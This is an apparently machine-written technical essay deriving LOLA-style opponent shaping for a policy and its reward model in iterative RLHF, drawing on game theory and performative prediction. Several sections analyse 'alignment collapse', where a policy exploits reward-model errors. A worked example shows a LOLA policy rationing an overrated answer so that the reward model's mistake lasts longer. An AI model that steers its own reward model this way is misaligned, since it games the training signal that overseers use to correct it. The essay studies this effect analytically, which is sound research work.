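# Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) and its successors when the other learner is a reward model

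## What happens when a policy and its reward model keep learning from each other?

Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) is a rule for training one learner while others are also learning. The learner predicts the others' next updates and accounts for its own effect on them. Researchers devised LOLA for games between agents, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but a similar situation arises in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one model writes text and another scores it. When developers train the two in alternation, each model's progress changes what the other has to learn.

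The policy is the model that writes the outputs. The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a numerical score, and developers train it on people's judgements of earlier outputs. It scores outputs in place of human raters during reinforcement learning, which needs far more scores than they could supply.

### The training loop

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard pipeline into three stages: developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, fit a reward model to human rankings of its outputs, and then optimise the policy against that reward model. Iterative RLHF repeats the last two stages with fresh data. One round runs as follows, largely as described in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025).

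1. The current policy generates several outputs for each prompt in a batch.
2. Human raters label the outputs, usually by choosing the better of two.
3. Developers refit the reward model to the labels.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy so that its outputs score higher, and the next round begins with the new policy.

Write θ for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. In step 4 the policy climbs an objective that Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, give in essence as

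J(θ, φ) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

E is the average over prompts and the policy's outputs y for them, and r(y) is the reward model's score. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, often the fine-tuned model that training started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

In step 3 the reward model descends a loss L(θ, φ). In the simplest, pointwise version, each output y has a numerical label h(y), and the loss is the average of ½(r(y) − h(y))² over the policy's outputs, plus a regularisation term. Practical systems more often use comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers output y₁ to output y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training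 then minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the labelled pairs.

The pairwise loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a difference between scores on two different prompts may not mean anything. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of chat models at Meta, when they tried to identify hard prompts by their low average scores. The averages often reflected length and the number of turns in the conversation. The pointwise loss does change when every score shifts, and it is easier to analyse, so Gauthier and his co-authors develop their theory for the pointwise loss before extending it to pairs.

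Developers differ in how often they retrain the reward model and the policy. Nie and colleagues took a social-chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. They added newly labelled data to the reward model's training set as they went, apparently because its accuracy fell on newer batches. A reward model with training data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 61 per cent of interactive-chat pairs from that month's batch, but in only 50 to 51 per cent of pairs from the three later batches, which is about chance. Adding the December batch to the training data brought accuracy on that batch to 67 per cent, against 55 per cent for the preceding reward model. Changes in the policy may have contributed to the decline, but user traffic and the product were changing too, and some of the compared replies came from a pool of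 models or from rewriting prompts instead of the latest policy.

By contrast, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses an existing public reward model and collects no new labels, so its policy has no influence on the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model within every step of reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats repeated updating of reward models as a normal part of RLHF, but none of these works counts how many laboratories do it. Developers also usually keep the reward model fixed while the policy trains, even if they retrain it afterwards. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this because a fixed reward model provides a stationary objective.

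### Score, label and true worth

The score r(y) and the label h(y) both differ from the output's true worth, U(y). In an invented example, a policy answers a medical question fluently but wrongly, and the answer's true worth is 0.2. A hurried rater labels it 0.9, and a reward model trained on few such answers scores it 0.6. The reward model's error against the label, e(y) = r(y) − h(y), is then −0.3. Retraining on this answer removes that error by raising the score to 0.9, which moves it further from the true worth.

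Retraining therefore corrects the reward model only towards the labels, and only where there are data. An output that the policy never produces is never labelled, so its score can stay wrong indefinitely. Gauthier and colleagues use one function, U, as both the label and the true worth of an output. That suits a study of reward-model error, but it leaves out rater error. Judging whether a better fit to the labels is a good thing requires keeping the labels separate from true worth.

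The twelfth version of Meta's chat model shows that a reward model's scores can rise without a matching gain in what they are meant to predict. On user traffic, the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, whereas successful versions had stayed between 50 and 65 per cent. On internal traffic, this win rate dropped to 43.7 per cent. In a seven-day test with real users, the number of people who engaged barely changed (+0.05 per cent), and the amount they engaged fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable, and they now treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning. Even a reward model that predicted engagement perfectly would not determine U(y), the reply's worth to the user, because engagement is the company's target and is not the same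 as that worth.

### The loop as a game

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) defines a differentiable game as a set of players, each with its own parameters and its own twice continuously differentiable loss, which may depend on every player's parameters. The RLHF loop fits this definition if the models are smooth enough. The policy's loss, −J(θ, φ), depends on the reward model's parameters φ because they determine the scores. The reward model's loss depends on the policy's parameters θ because they determine which outputs enter the average squared error, and how often, although the squared error for any single output does not contain θ.

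A small example, constructed for illustration, makes the dependence concrete. The policy can produce only two outputs, A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so p plays the part of θ. The labels are 1 for A and 0 for B. The reward model is too coarse to tell them apart and gives both the same score φ. Its loss is

L(p, φ) = ½[p(φ − 1)² + (1 − p)φ²],

and the minimum lies at φ = p. A policy that produces A more often thus leads to a retrained reward model with higher scores for everything.

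A naive learner follows the gradient of its own loss and treats the other players as fixed. In the example, A and B score the same, so changing p at a fixed φ does not change the reward, and a naive policy has no gradient to follow. A KL penalty would only hold it at the reference policy.

Two naive learners may also fail to settle. Letcher and colleagues give an example in which one player controls x and has loss xy, while the other controls y and has loss −xy. At the origin, neither can improve alone. From any other starting point, each simultaneous gradient step with learning rate α multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + α², so the players spiral outwards however small α is. This happens because each player's step changes the other's loss. Gradient descent on a single loss would not behave this way with a small enough learning rate.

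A fixed point is a point where every player's own gradient is zero, so naive learners do not move from it. Letcher and colleagues classify fixed points using the game's Hessian, a matrix that describes how each player's gradient changes when any player's parameters change. A fixed point is stable if this matrix is positive semi-definite there. Roughly, this means that if the players are moved slightly in any direction, their gradient steps do not carry them further in that direction.

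They prefer stable fixed points to the more familiar Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by moving alone. If both players have the loss xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium but not a stable fixed point, and the two could lower their losses without limit by moving in opposite directions. Their convergence results also require the Hessian to be invertible. The A-and-B example doesn't meet this condition, because every pair with φ = p is a fixed point and so the Hessian is singular along that whole line.

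### Many rounds of alignment

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens when a policy's outputs feed back into its training over many rounds. They analyse Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which fits the policy directly to pairwise preferences with no separate reward model, and obtain similar results for the better-known Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). In each round, the new policy is the reference policy reweighted towards outputs that tend to be preferred to the currently sampled outputs. Three settings, written here as λ, ρ and κ, govern the process. λ is the share of sampled outputs that comes from the current policy, ρ is the degree to which the reference policy follows the current one instead of staying with a fixed base model, and κ is the strength of the update, the inverse of the KL penalty weight β.

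Preferences can run in a circle, for instance when different raters care about different qualities. Let A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each with probability ½ + m. An even mixture of the three is then a fixed point, but Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable whenever

ρ² + κ²λ²m²/3 > 1.

The policy then keeps oscillating around the mixture. With m = 0.3, fully on-policy sampling and a fixed reference, the formula gives a threshold of κ ≈ 5.8. If the reference follows the current policy with ρ = 0.9, the threshold drops to about 2.5. A separate theorem guarantees convergence from any starting point when the updates are gentle enough, which for the same cycle with a fixed reference means κ up to about 3.8.

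When preferences rank outputs consistently, without cycles, and the margin of preference grows with distance in the ranking, the policy concentrates on the top output. If the reference follows the policy completely (ρ = 1), the probability of the top output tends to 1. Anchoring to a fixed base model prevents this total collapse, but the policy still gets closer to it as κλ/(1 − ρ) grows.

To test this, Chen and colleagues built preference tables from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of human ratings, with four responses to each prompt. They obtained 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 with a strong ranking, and ran the process for 3,000 rounds on each. Oscillation grew with ρ and with κλ on the cyclic tables, and variety shrank on the others. The evidence is limited because these are simulations over four fixed responses, not training runs of a language model, and because the cycles are partly an artifact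 of comparing each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality. Still, the simulations show that the loop can be unstable without a faulty reward model, since the preferences never change and no reward model sits between them and the policy.

### Stable points and optima

Even when retraining converges, it may not converge to the best available model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictors whose predictions change the data on which developers later retrain them. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest and so raise that risk. They call a model performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce.

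Their example is a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's natural bias and ε is the effect of the prediction. (Here θ belongs to the predictor, not to a policy.) The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, retraining from zero gives 0.1, 0.12, 0.124 and eventually 0.125, where prediction and coin agree. The optimum is about 0.167, although the coin's actual bias is then only 0.133. The optimal model exaggerates because this makes the coin more lopsided and hence easier to predict, and its expected squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344). A model that accounts for its own influence can therefore have lower loss but worse calibration.

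Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. If the loss also changes at a bounded rate as the data change, the distance between stable points and optima is at most proportional to the strength of that response. Without such conditions, retraining may not converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

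These guarantees apply only loosely to RLHF. They assume a strongly convex loss, which a neural reward model does not in general have. They also assume that the same reward model always produces the same data. This can fail when the policy keeps its parameters from one round to the next, because training against the same reward model can then start from different policies and produce different data.

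### Leader and follower

Game theory distinguishes the two kinds of point by the order of moves. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move first and a follower then plays a best response, the move that best serves its own objective given the leader's. The leader anticipates this response when choosing its move. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that publishes a credit classifier and applicants who adjust their details to suit it. They show that their performative optimum is then the Stackelberg equilibrium, with the bank, which does the scoring, as leader.

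Gauthier and colleagues reverse the roles. The policy leads by committing to θ, which fixes the distribution of training data, and the reward model follows with φ*(θ), the parameters that minimise L(θ, φ) on those data. The policy's real objective becomes

F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

This approximation is reasonable when developers train the reward model nearly to convergence between policy updates. Other cited work makes the reward model the leader, so the order of play is a modelling choice rather than a fact about RLHF.

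In the example with outputs A and B, the follower's response is φ* = p, so without a KL penalty the leader's objective is F(p) = p, which is highest when the policy produces only A, the output with the higher label. The naive update would leave the policy unchanged. Moving to A is an improvement only if A is truly worth more than B, and the calculation doesn't include the outputs' true worth.

Standard RLHF differentiates the policy's objective J with the reward model's parameters φ held fixed, so it ignores how the policy's parameters θ affect φ. Gauthier and colleagues attribute what they call alignment collapse to this omission. In alignment collapse, the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining reinforces them. LOLA is one way to account for the policy's influence, and it does so by differentiating through the reward model's next update instead of its full best response.

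## How does LOLA differentiate through another learner's update?

LOLA predicts that the other learner will take one ordinary gradient step, whereas a naive learner assumes that the other learner does not change. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the rule in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* for agents that maximise returns, but the derivation below uses losses, as most later work does.

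### The three parts of the gradient

Learner 1 has parameters θ¹ and loss L¹, and learner 2 has parameters θ² and loss L². The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for differentiation with respect to θ¹ and θ². If learner 2 is naive, its next step is

Δθ² = −α∇₂L²(θ¹, θ²),

where α is the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that learner 1 assumes for learner 2. Learner 1 then minimises

L¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

instead of L¹(θ¹, θ²). The predicted step Δθ² itself depends on θ¹, because learner 2's gradient does. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

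L¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ L¹ + (∇₂L¹)ᵀΔθ².

Both factors in the last product depend on θ¹, so the product rule yields two terms, and the whole gradient has three:

∇₁L¹ + (∇₂₁L¹)ᵀΔθ² + (∇₁Δθ²)ᵀ∇₂L¹.

The first term is the ordinary gradient that a naive learner would follow. The second, the LookAhead term, corrects this gradient for learner 2's predicted move while treating that move as fixed. Here ∇₂₁L¹ is the matrix of mixed second derivatives, which describes how the slope of L¹ in one learner's parameters changes with the other's. The third, the shaping term, multiplies the effect of θ¹ on learner 2's step by the effect of that step on learner 1's loss. Substituting the naive step gives −α(∇₂₁L²)ᵀ∇₂L¹, which is zero if learner 2's gradient does not depend on θ¹.

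A made-up example in which each learner has one parameter illustrates the terms. Learner 1 controls x and has loss xy + ½y². Learner 2 controls y and has loss ½(y − x)², so it moves y towards x. Let x = 1, y = 2 and α = 0.1.

The ordinary gradient is the slope of L¹ in x, which is y = 2. Learner 2's predicted step changes y by −0.1, so the LookAhead term is also −0.1. Raising x by one unit would raise learner 2's step by 0.1, and learner 1's loss rises by x + y = 3 per unit of y, so the shaping term is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. This term makes learner 1 lower x further, because a lower x also leads to a lower y after learner 2's step.

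| Rule | Gradient in x |
|---|---|
| Naive learning | 2.00 |
| LookAhead (first two terms) | 1.90 |
| LOLA as published in 2017 (first and third terms) | 2.30 |
| Taylor LOLA (all three terms) | 2.20 |
| Exact LOLA | 2.19 |

The 2017 rule leaves out the middle term. Foerster and his co-authors wanted to focus on shaping and left the term's effect to future work. Letcher and colleagues restored the term and relied on it for the stability results of their method, SOS. Usage still varies, and *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) writes the LOLA update without the term.

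The last two rows of the table differ because a Taylor expansion is only an approximation. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls the rule that differentiates L¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) directly "exact LOLA". This rule evaluates the slopes of L¹ at learner 2's predicted parameters, whereas Taylor LOLA evaluates them at the current ones. The two agree if L¹ is linear in θ², and otherwise the gap shrinks with the square of the look-ahead rate. The 2017 paper's "LOLA-Ex" differs from exact LOLA because it uses the Taylor rule, with derivatives calculated exactly instead of sampled.

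### Prediction without shaping

LookAhead is older than LOLA. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, studied repeated games with two players and two actions each. In their algorithm, a player predicts the opponent's strategy by moving the opponent's current strategy a short distance along the opponent's gradient, then climbs its own payoff gradient against that prediction. They proved that play converges to a Nash equilibrium if the prediction distance is small enough, even when only one player predicts and the other uses plain gradient ascent. If the distance is too large, the players can end up at a point that is not an equilibrium. Earlier work had shown only that average payoffs converge when both players use plain gradient ascent.

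In the game with losses xy and −xy, two naive learners spiral outwards. Two LookAhead learners spiral inwards for any α below 1, because each step multiplies their squared distance from the origin by 1 − α² + α⁴, which is less than 1.

Letcher and colleagues named LookAhead and extended it to all differentiable games. A LookAhead learner minimises the same objective as LOLA but does not differentiate through Δθ². They argue that treating Δθ² as fixed is more accurate when players move simultaneously, because learner 2 cannot respond to learner 1's new parameters until the next step. This argument is weaker in iterative RLHF, where developers refit the reward model to outputs from a policy that has already been updated.

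### What a LOLA learner has to know

Besides its own gradient, which is all a naive learner needs, LOLA requires the other learner's parameters, loss and learning rate, and the mixed second derivatives of that loss. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) compares shaping methods by similar requirements, including whether they need the opponent's policy, its payoffs or an assumed learning rule.

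The other learner's learning rate is the easiest to replace with a guess. Willi and colleagues note that the look-ahead rate may differ from the other learner's actual rate. Both extra terms in Taylor LOLA are proportional to the look-ahead rate, so guessing twice the true rate doubles them.

If learner 1 cannot see the other learner's parameters, it can estimate them. Foerster, Chen and their co-authors fitted a model of the opponent's policy to its observed actions by maximum likelihood and used the fitted parameters in the LOLA rule. They tested this in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns one point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. LOLA agents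 using fitted models did so about 60 per cent of the time, and naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

Learner 1 doesn't have to store the full matrix of second derivatives, which is large because it has one entry for every pair of parameters. It needs only the product of that matrix with the vector v = ∇₂L¹. To get this product, it can hold v fixed, compute the single number vᵀ∇₂L², and differentiate that number with respect to θ¹.

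In reinforcement learning, the agents usually cannot calculate expected returns and have to estimate the derivatives from sampled episodes. Let R² be learner 2's return in an episode τ, and let π¹(τ) and π²(τ) be the probabilities that the two policies gave to their own actions in it. The mixed derivative of learner 2's expected return is then

E[R² · ∇₁ log π¹(τ) · (∇₂ log π²(τ))ᵀ].

Each episode gives one vector for each learner, pointing in the direction that would make that learner's actions in the episode more likely. The estimator multiplies the two vectors, weights the result by R² and averages over episodes. The formula holds because the learners choose their actions independently given the state. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and Foerster, Chen and their co-authors used batches of 4,000 episodes.

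Ordinary automatic differentiation cannot produce this estimate from a standard policy-gradient step for learner 2, because that step treats learner 1 as part of the environment. Learner 1's parameters affect which actions are sampled but do not appear in the formula that the software differentiates, so the shaping term is lost. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, solved this by multiplying each reward by a factor that always equals 1 but whose derivatives carry the missing dependence on the sampling probabilities. Their LOLA-DiCE differentiates through the sampled update directly, without a Taylor expansion, and can look ahead several steps instead of one. In a comparison on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, averaged over five runs, it learned to cooperate with batches of 64, while the original estimator showed no stable learning at that size. *A Theoretical Understanding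 of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the published code used a single fixed random seed and that results varied greatly with the seed.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

LOLA is known mainly for its results in one game, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting is always better in a single round, but in repeated play, a strategy such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, can sustain cooperation.

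Foerster, Chen and their co-authors gave each agent a memory of one round, so a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.96 per round. The game is simple enough that they could calculate expected returns exactly and compare exact derivatives with sampled ones. They trained each pairing 50 times.

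| Pair of learners | Tit-for-tat play | Average return per round (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact derivatives | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) |
| LOLA, exact derivatives | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) |
| Naive, sampled derivatives | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) |
| LOLA, sampled derivatives | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) |

The returns are easier to interpret than the percentages. Mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −2, so LOLA pairs cooperated nearly all the time and naive pairs almost never did. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated throughout, their average would have been about −1.8. The percentages also cannot be shares of runs, since 81.0 per cent of 50 is not a whole number. They apparently include partial credit for policies that resemble tit-for-tat without achieving cooperation.

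A LOLA agent averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners paired together (−1.99 each), but the LOLA agent gained more. This is the tested pairing closest to a policy that anticipates an ordinary reward model, because only one side looks ahead. In the same experiments, two LOLA agents averaged −1.04. A second-order agent, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, did no better against a LOLA agent, scoring −1.17. Willi and colleagues later developed COLA to address the mismatch that arises when two LOLA agents each assume the other is a naive learner.

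LOLA also helped in matching pennies, a zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time. With exact derivatives, LOLA agents reached that equilibrium 98.8 per cent of the time by the paper's measure, and naive learners never did.

Later experiments show that cooperation comes from the shaping term. Letcher and colleagues found that LOLA agents with all three terms mostly played tit-for-tat in the same game, whereas LookAhead agents, which lack only the shaping term, mostly defected. The 2017 agents, which had the shaping term but not the LookAhead term, also cooperated.

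The result is less robust to changes in how the agents represent their policies. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) used a stricter test: a run passed only if the agents earned over 80 per cent of the best joint reward and cooperated less than 65 per cent of the time after the other's defection. With five-number policies and tuned settings, LOLA passed in all 20 runs wherever the payoffs posed a real dilemma. With neural-network policies, it often failed when the benefit of cooperation was small, which led them to develop POLA.

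### Why shaping produces reciprocity

No one programmed tit-for-tat into LOLA, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that its appearance surprised the researchers. A simplified version of the game, worked out here for illustration, shows where it comes from. In the payoffs above, a player starts at −2, gains 2 if the other player cooperates, and loses 1 if it cooperates itself.

Suppose learner 1 cooperates with probability p after learner 2 has cooperated and with probability q after learner 2 has defected. Learner 2 cooperates with probability c in every round. With a discount factor γ, and leaving out constants, learner 2's average return is

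2γ[q + (p − q)c] − c.

Its slope in c is 2γ(p − q) − 1. At γ = 0.96, a naive learner 2 therefore becomes more cooperative only if p − q exceeds about 0.52, which means learner 1 must respond much more favourably to cooperation than to defection.

A naive learner 1 will not develop such a policy. Its return, again leaving out constants, is 2c − γ[q + (p − q)c], which has slope −γc in p and −γ(1 − c) in q. Cooperating reduces its return in either case, so it lowers both probabilities and ends up always defecting. LookAhead replaces c with its predicted value, so both slopes remain negative or zero, in line with the defection that Letcher and colleagues observed.

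The shaping term accounts for learner 1's influence on c. Raising p increases learner 2's next step in c by 2αγ per unit, and raising q reduces it by the same amount. Each extra unit of c is worth 2 − γ(p − q) to learner 1, and this value is always positive. The shaping term therefore pushes p up and q down, towards tit-for-tat.

Whether p rises depends on the look-ahead rate. Under the 2017 rule, starting from p = q, the shaping term outweighs the ordinary gradient if α is greater than c/4. At full tit-for-tat with a fully cooperative partner, the threshold is about 0.48. A learner with a small look-ahead rate can therefore model its partner correctly and still drift towards defection.

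A learner shapes another to increase its own return, and reciprocity appears here because learner 1 gains when the other learner cooperates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested shaping between language-model agents in several repeated games. One shaping agent reduced its own cooperation while keeping its opponent cooperating, and the opponent ended with a lower payoff than it would have received under mutual defection.

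### A learner with nothing to gain

Tit-for-tat works on a learner whose return depends on other players' actions. A reward model has no such return and takes no actions in a game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats RLHF as a game between the policy optimiser and the designer who chooses the reward model, and the reward model is not a player. Gauthier and colleagues make the reward model the follower, but even in that role it only minimises its fitting loss.

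The reward model's fitting loss falls when its scores move closer to the labels, whether those scores are high or low, so a policy cannot reward the model for high scores or penalize it for low ones.

The reward model is more like learner 2 in the example with x and y, which only fitted its parameter to a target. Learner 1 could still influence learner 2, because x determined the target. A policy has less control over the reward model if raters label each output the same way however often it appears, because it can then influence only which errors weigh most in the reward model's training loss.

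## What does the LOLA gradient become when the other learner is a reward model?

A policy influences its reward model by changing which outputs people label, and LOLA accounts for this influence by changing the policy's reward. Differentiating through the reward model's next update still gives an ordinary policy gradient, but each output's reward becomes its score plus two terms. The first is the change that the update will make to that output's score. The second is the effect that labelling the output will have on the scores of the policy's outputs in general.

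### Substituting the reward model's step

The derivation uses the pointwise loss and leaves prompts out of the notation. The policy produces output y with probability π(y), and E is the average over its outputs. ∇r(y), without a subscript, is the gradient of y's score with respect to the reward model's parameters φ. The reward model's naive step is

Δφ = −η E[e(y)∇r(y)] − η∇Ω(φ),

where Ω is the regularisation term. A LOLA policy maximises J(θ, φ + Δφ), and for a small step

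J(θ, φ + Δφ) ≈ J(θ, φ) + ḡᵀΔφ, with ḡ = E[∇r(y)].

The vector ḡ is the direction in which changing φ raises the policy's average score fastest. The KL penalty does not contain φ, so it adds no term to ḡ.

Both ḡ and Δφ are averages over the policy's outputs, so both depend on θ. Policy-gradient methods rest on the identity

∇_θ E[f(y)] = E[f(y) ∇_θ log π(y)],

which holds for any f that does not itself depend on θ. A learner that follows this gradient makes outputs with a high f(y) more likely, so f acts as a reward. Applying the identity to each factor of ḡᵀΔφ in turn gives

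LookAhead term = E[(∇r(y)ᵀΔφ) ∇_θ log π(y)],

shaping term = E[−η e(y)⟨∇r(y), ḡ⟩ ∇_θ log π(y)],

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. The whole LOLA gradient is therefore the usual policy gradient, KL penalty included, on the reward

r(y) + ∇r(y)ᵀΔφ − η e(y)⟨∇r(y), ḡ⟩.

To first order, the middle part is the predicted change in y's score, so a LookAhead policy trains on the scores predicted for after the next reward-model step. The last part depends on the sign of the error. If raising y's score also tends to raise the scores of the policy's other outputs, the inner product is positive. In that case, an overrated output gets a penalty, because labeling it will lower the policy's average score, and an underrated output gets a bonus.

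The two extra rewards are easy to confuse. Let K(y, y′) = ⟨∇r(y), ∇r(y′)⟩, which measures how far a parameter change that raises the score of y′ also raises the score of y. Without regularisation, the extra rewards for y are

- LookAhead: −η times the average of e(y′)K(y, y′) over the policy's outputs y′;
- shaping: −η e(y) times the average of K(y, y′) over the same outputs.

LookAhead adjusts an output's reward for how all labelled errors affect that output's score, while shaping adjusts it for how that output's own error affects all scores. The two rewards have the same average over the policy's outputs but can differ greatly on individual outputs.

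Developers own the reward model, so they have most of the information that LOLA requires. They know the model's parameters, loss and learning rate, which a player in a game would have to guess, but they don't know h(y) for outputs that nobody has labelled yet. Sampling is also simpler than in a game. The estimator that Foerster and colleagues derived multiplies two random vectors for each episode, one per policy, whereas a reward model takes no actions and contributes no such vector. Automatic differentiation needs the same care as in games, because the squared error on a sampled output does not contain θ. Software that differentiated through a reward-model step on a fixed batch of text would therefore return a shaping term of zero.

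The formula assumes that all the training data come from the current policy. If the reward model also trains on stored outputs, a single step includes only part of the shaping effect. In a small simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the reward model trains on the latest 50 outputs, 5 of them new in each iteration. The shaping term for a single step is therefore a tenth of its full size, although the same outputs also influence later steps.

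The LessWrong post *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* explains a similar simplification for games, Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced in 2024. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the average action in the same situation. Advantage Alignment adds a term that depends on the opponent's advantage to the player's own, then applies an ordinary policy gradient without second derivatives. This result requires assumptions about how the opponent plays, whereas the reward-model version follows directly from the reward model's loss being an average over the policy's outputs.

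### An example with two answers

In a small constructed example, the policy can give answer A or answer B, and q is the share of its answers that are B. The reward model is a table with one score per answer. A scores 1 and has the label 1, so its error is zero. B scores 1.5 but has the label 0, so its error is 1.5. There is no KL penalty or regularisation.

B makes up a share q of the training data, so one reward-model step lowers its score by 1.5ηq. A's score stays at 1. After the step, the policy's average reward is

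(1 − q) · 1 + q(1.5 − 1.5ηq) = 1 + 0.5q − 1.5ηq².

A naive policy uses only the current difference in scores, and B scores 0.5 more than A, so its slope in q is +0.5. LookAhead uses B's predicted score, which is 1.125 when q = 0.5 and η = 0.5, so its slope is +0.125. LOLA differentiates the whole expression, which gives a slope of 0.5 − 3ηq, or −0.25 at the same values. Of the three rules, only LOLA reduces the share of B from this starting point.

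| Rule | Slope at q = 0.5, η = 0.5 | Share of B at which the policy settles |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | +0.5 | 1 |
| LookAhead | +0.125 | 2/3 |
| LOLA as published in 2017 | +0.125 | 2/3 |
| LOLA with all three terms | −0.25 | 1/3 |

The LookAhead term and the shaping term each contribute −0.375. They are equal because, in a table, a label changes only its own answer's score, so K(y, y′) is zero for two different answers. The 2017 rule, which lacks the LookAhead term, therefore gives the same slope as LookAhead.

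The LOLA policy still gives answer B, which has the label 0, a third of the time. At this share, q = 1/3, B's predicted score is 1.25, still higher than A's. In general, the optimal share is q = 1/(6η), up to the maximum of 1. For any look-ahead rate η up to 1/6, the LOLA policy therefore gives only answer B, as a naive policy would. At η = 0.1, for example, the slope is positive for every q.

The arithmetic matches that of a monopolist facing a linear demand curve. B's lead over A is like a profit margin that shrinks as the policy produces more of B. LookAhead treats the margin as fixed and increases production of B until the margin is gone. LOLA accounts for its own effect on the margin and stops at half that quantity, which preserves half the lead and lets the policy keep gaining from the mistaken score.

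Over several rounds, this restraint can prolong the use of B. Suppose the policy settles fully in each round and the reward model then takes one step at η = 0.5. A naive policy gives only B in the first round, which drops B's score to 0.75, and never gives it again. A LookAhead policy gives B two thirds of the time in the first round, which lowers its score to exactly 1, and then stops. A LOLA policy gives B in shares of 1/3, 1/5, 1/9, 1/17 and so on, because B's lead halves each round. These shares total about 0.76 of a round's output, compared with 1 for the naive policy and 0.67 for LookAhead. LOLA looks only one step ahead, a limitation that *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* also notes, while the reward model in this example takes many steps.

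### Full retraining in place of one step

Gauthier and colleagues calculate what happens when the reward model retrains all the way to its best fit φ*(θ). Their leader's objective is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), so they need the derivative of φ* with respect to θ. At the best fit, the gradient ∇_φL is zero for every θ. Differentiating this condition gives

H · dφ*/dθ + ∇²_φθ L = 0, and hence dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹∇²_φθ L.

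H is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward model's loss in φ, and ∇²_φθ L is the matrix of mixed derivatives. The chain rule then yields the total gradient, written here as a row vector:

∇F = ∇_θJ − (∇_φJ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇²_φθ L.

The first part is the standard policy gradient, evaluated after retraining. The second is the parameter-steering term, which standard RLHF omits.

They then rewrite the steering term with influence functions, a tool from robust statistics. The influence I(y) of a training example is the rate at which the best-fit parameters move when that example gets a little more weight. In the present notation, I(y) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(y), where ℓ(y) is the loss on output y. Producing an output more often gives it more weight in the reward model's training, so the derivative of φ* is an average of influences, weighted by ∇_θ log π(y). The total gradient is therefore an ordinary policy gradient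 on what they call the implicit effective reward:

r(y) + ⟨ḡ, I(y)⟩, with r and ḡ evaluated at φ*.

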